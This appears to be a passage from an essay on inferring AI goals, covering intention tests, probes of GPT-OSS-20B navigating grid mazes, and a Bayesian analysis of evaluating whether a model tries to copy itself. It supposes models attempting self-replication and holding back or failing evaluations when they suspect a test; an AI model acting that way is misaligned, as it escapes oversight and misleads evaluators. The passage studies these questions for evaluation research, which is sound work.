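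This is promising for goals that a system can't reach, because the experimenters supply the outcome. They could copy the model that lacks tools and show it convincing evidence that the copy exists. If the model then stopped sending commands, but carried on when they told it about an unrelated file instead, that would suggest that the commands had been aimed at making a copy. The observer could also see what makes the behaviour stop, which is the clue that Taylor objects is missing.

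Ward and colleagues prove that the test matches their definition of intention when an agent would respond in the best possible way to any change in its environment and would switch behaviour only if the alternative were strictly better. A system that keeps sending useless commands isn't such an agent, so for it the test provides evidence of intention but not proof.

Announcing an outcome can also change the system in other ways. GPT-4 translated a French text containing instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had been translating to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that naming the explosive may have led GPT-4 to recognise what the text was, or to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. Likewise, a model might stop sending commands because the announcement reminded it that it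 isn't supposed to copy itself.

### A model in a maze

Another way to judge a system by its own view of the world is to look for that view inside it. Arghal and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model that had to move through grids one square at a time. The model was given the whole grid as text. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, some open and others full of walls.

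In the smallest grids, 97.3 per cent of the model's moves were on a shortest path to the goal, compared with 78.7 per cent in the largest grids and 66.6 per cent in the most maze-like ones. These numbers alone don't show whether the model was failing to pursue the goal or was mistaken about where the walls were.

The researchers trained a *probe*, a small network that predicts what is in each square from the model's activations. It got roughly 70 per cent of squares right. It usually placed the model and the goal close to their true positions but was worse at finding walls. The researchers treated the resulting map as the model's picture of the grid and worked out the best moves on it.

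On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were best according to the decoded map. Among moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were best according to the decoded map, ranging from 37.4 to 88.4 per cent across conditions. Arghal and colleagues conclude that inaccurate representations, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, can explain a substantial share of the failures.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the 57.9 per cent probably overstates the support for it. An open grid often has two best moves out of four, so some mistakes would fit a wrong map by chance. The decoded map also differs somewhat from the model's own representation of the grid, since in most conditions the moves fitted the real grid slightly better. The probe evidently missed information that the model had, because moves that were wrong on the decoded map were often right on the real grid, in 61.1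 per cent of cases for the largest grids and 86.6 per cent for the smallest.

The researchers also tried to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. Their best probe got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the model had reasoned about the grid in writing, and 66.5 per cent afterwards. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the next five moves in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent by chance. So the activations contained some information about several moves ahead, though not much.

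None of this shows that the decoded information produces the moves. When Arghal and colleagues replaced the activations in a single layer with those from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different position, the chosen move didn't change in any of 456 attempts. Replacing them in every layer at once always changed it. The information may be spread across many layers, but the experiment doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe decodes.

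Another experiment shows how behaviour can suggest the wrong goal. In some grids the model needed a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. An observer who saw only those moves might think the model's goal was to collect keys. The researchers suspect that it had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

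The goal was always reachable in the main experiments. A useful next step would be to wall it off completely and see whether the model still walked towards it. If the decoded map showed a gap in the wall, the model might be mistaken about whether it could reach the goal, like the pianist at breakfast. If the map showed a solid wall and the model walked up to it anyway, it could be acting out of habit or trying to follow an instruction it couldn't carry out. But this comparison depends on the probe detecting walls, which is what it does worst.

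### What an evaluator may conclude from failure

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a language model is trying to copy itself. With its tools connected, it would succeed in 80 per cent of attempts, and a model that wasn't trying would never make a copy. She runs three tests and finds no copies.

If the tools were connected, a model that was trying would fail all three tests with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. Her estimate should fall from 10 per cent to

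(0.1 × 0.008) ÷ (0.1 × 0.008 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.0009,

or about 0.09 per cent. If the tools were disconnected, the model would fail whether or not it was trying, so 0.008 becomes 1 and the answer stays at 10 per cent. A thousand such failures would not change it. She may conclude that the model can't copy itself under those conditions, but nothing about what it would do if somebody reconnected the network.

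The first calculation also assumes that a model with the goal would pursue it during a test. Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with unwanted goals might behave well, or deliberately fail an evaluation, when this serves those goals. If half of the models with the goal of copying themselves held back whenever they suspected a test, the probability of three failures would rise from 0.008 to about 0.5, and the evaluator's estimate would fall only to about 5 per cent.

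She can learn more by recording what the model does before it fails. If it tried several different approaches and stopped once she supplied a copy, that would be good evidence that it was trying to get one, even if none of the approaches could have worked. This wouldn't show whose goal it was, since a model may try hard at an impossible task because someone asked it to, and Everitt and colleagues measured only how far models pursued goals that the researchers had given them. If the model made no attempts, she would need to know whether it had noticed that its tools were missing, because a system that wants a copy and knows it can't make one has no reason to try.
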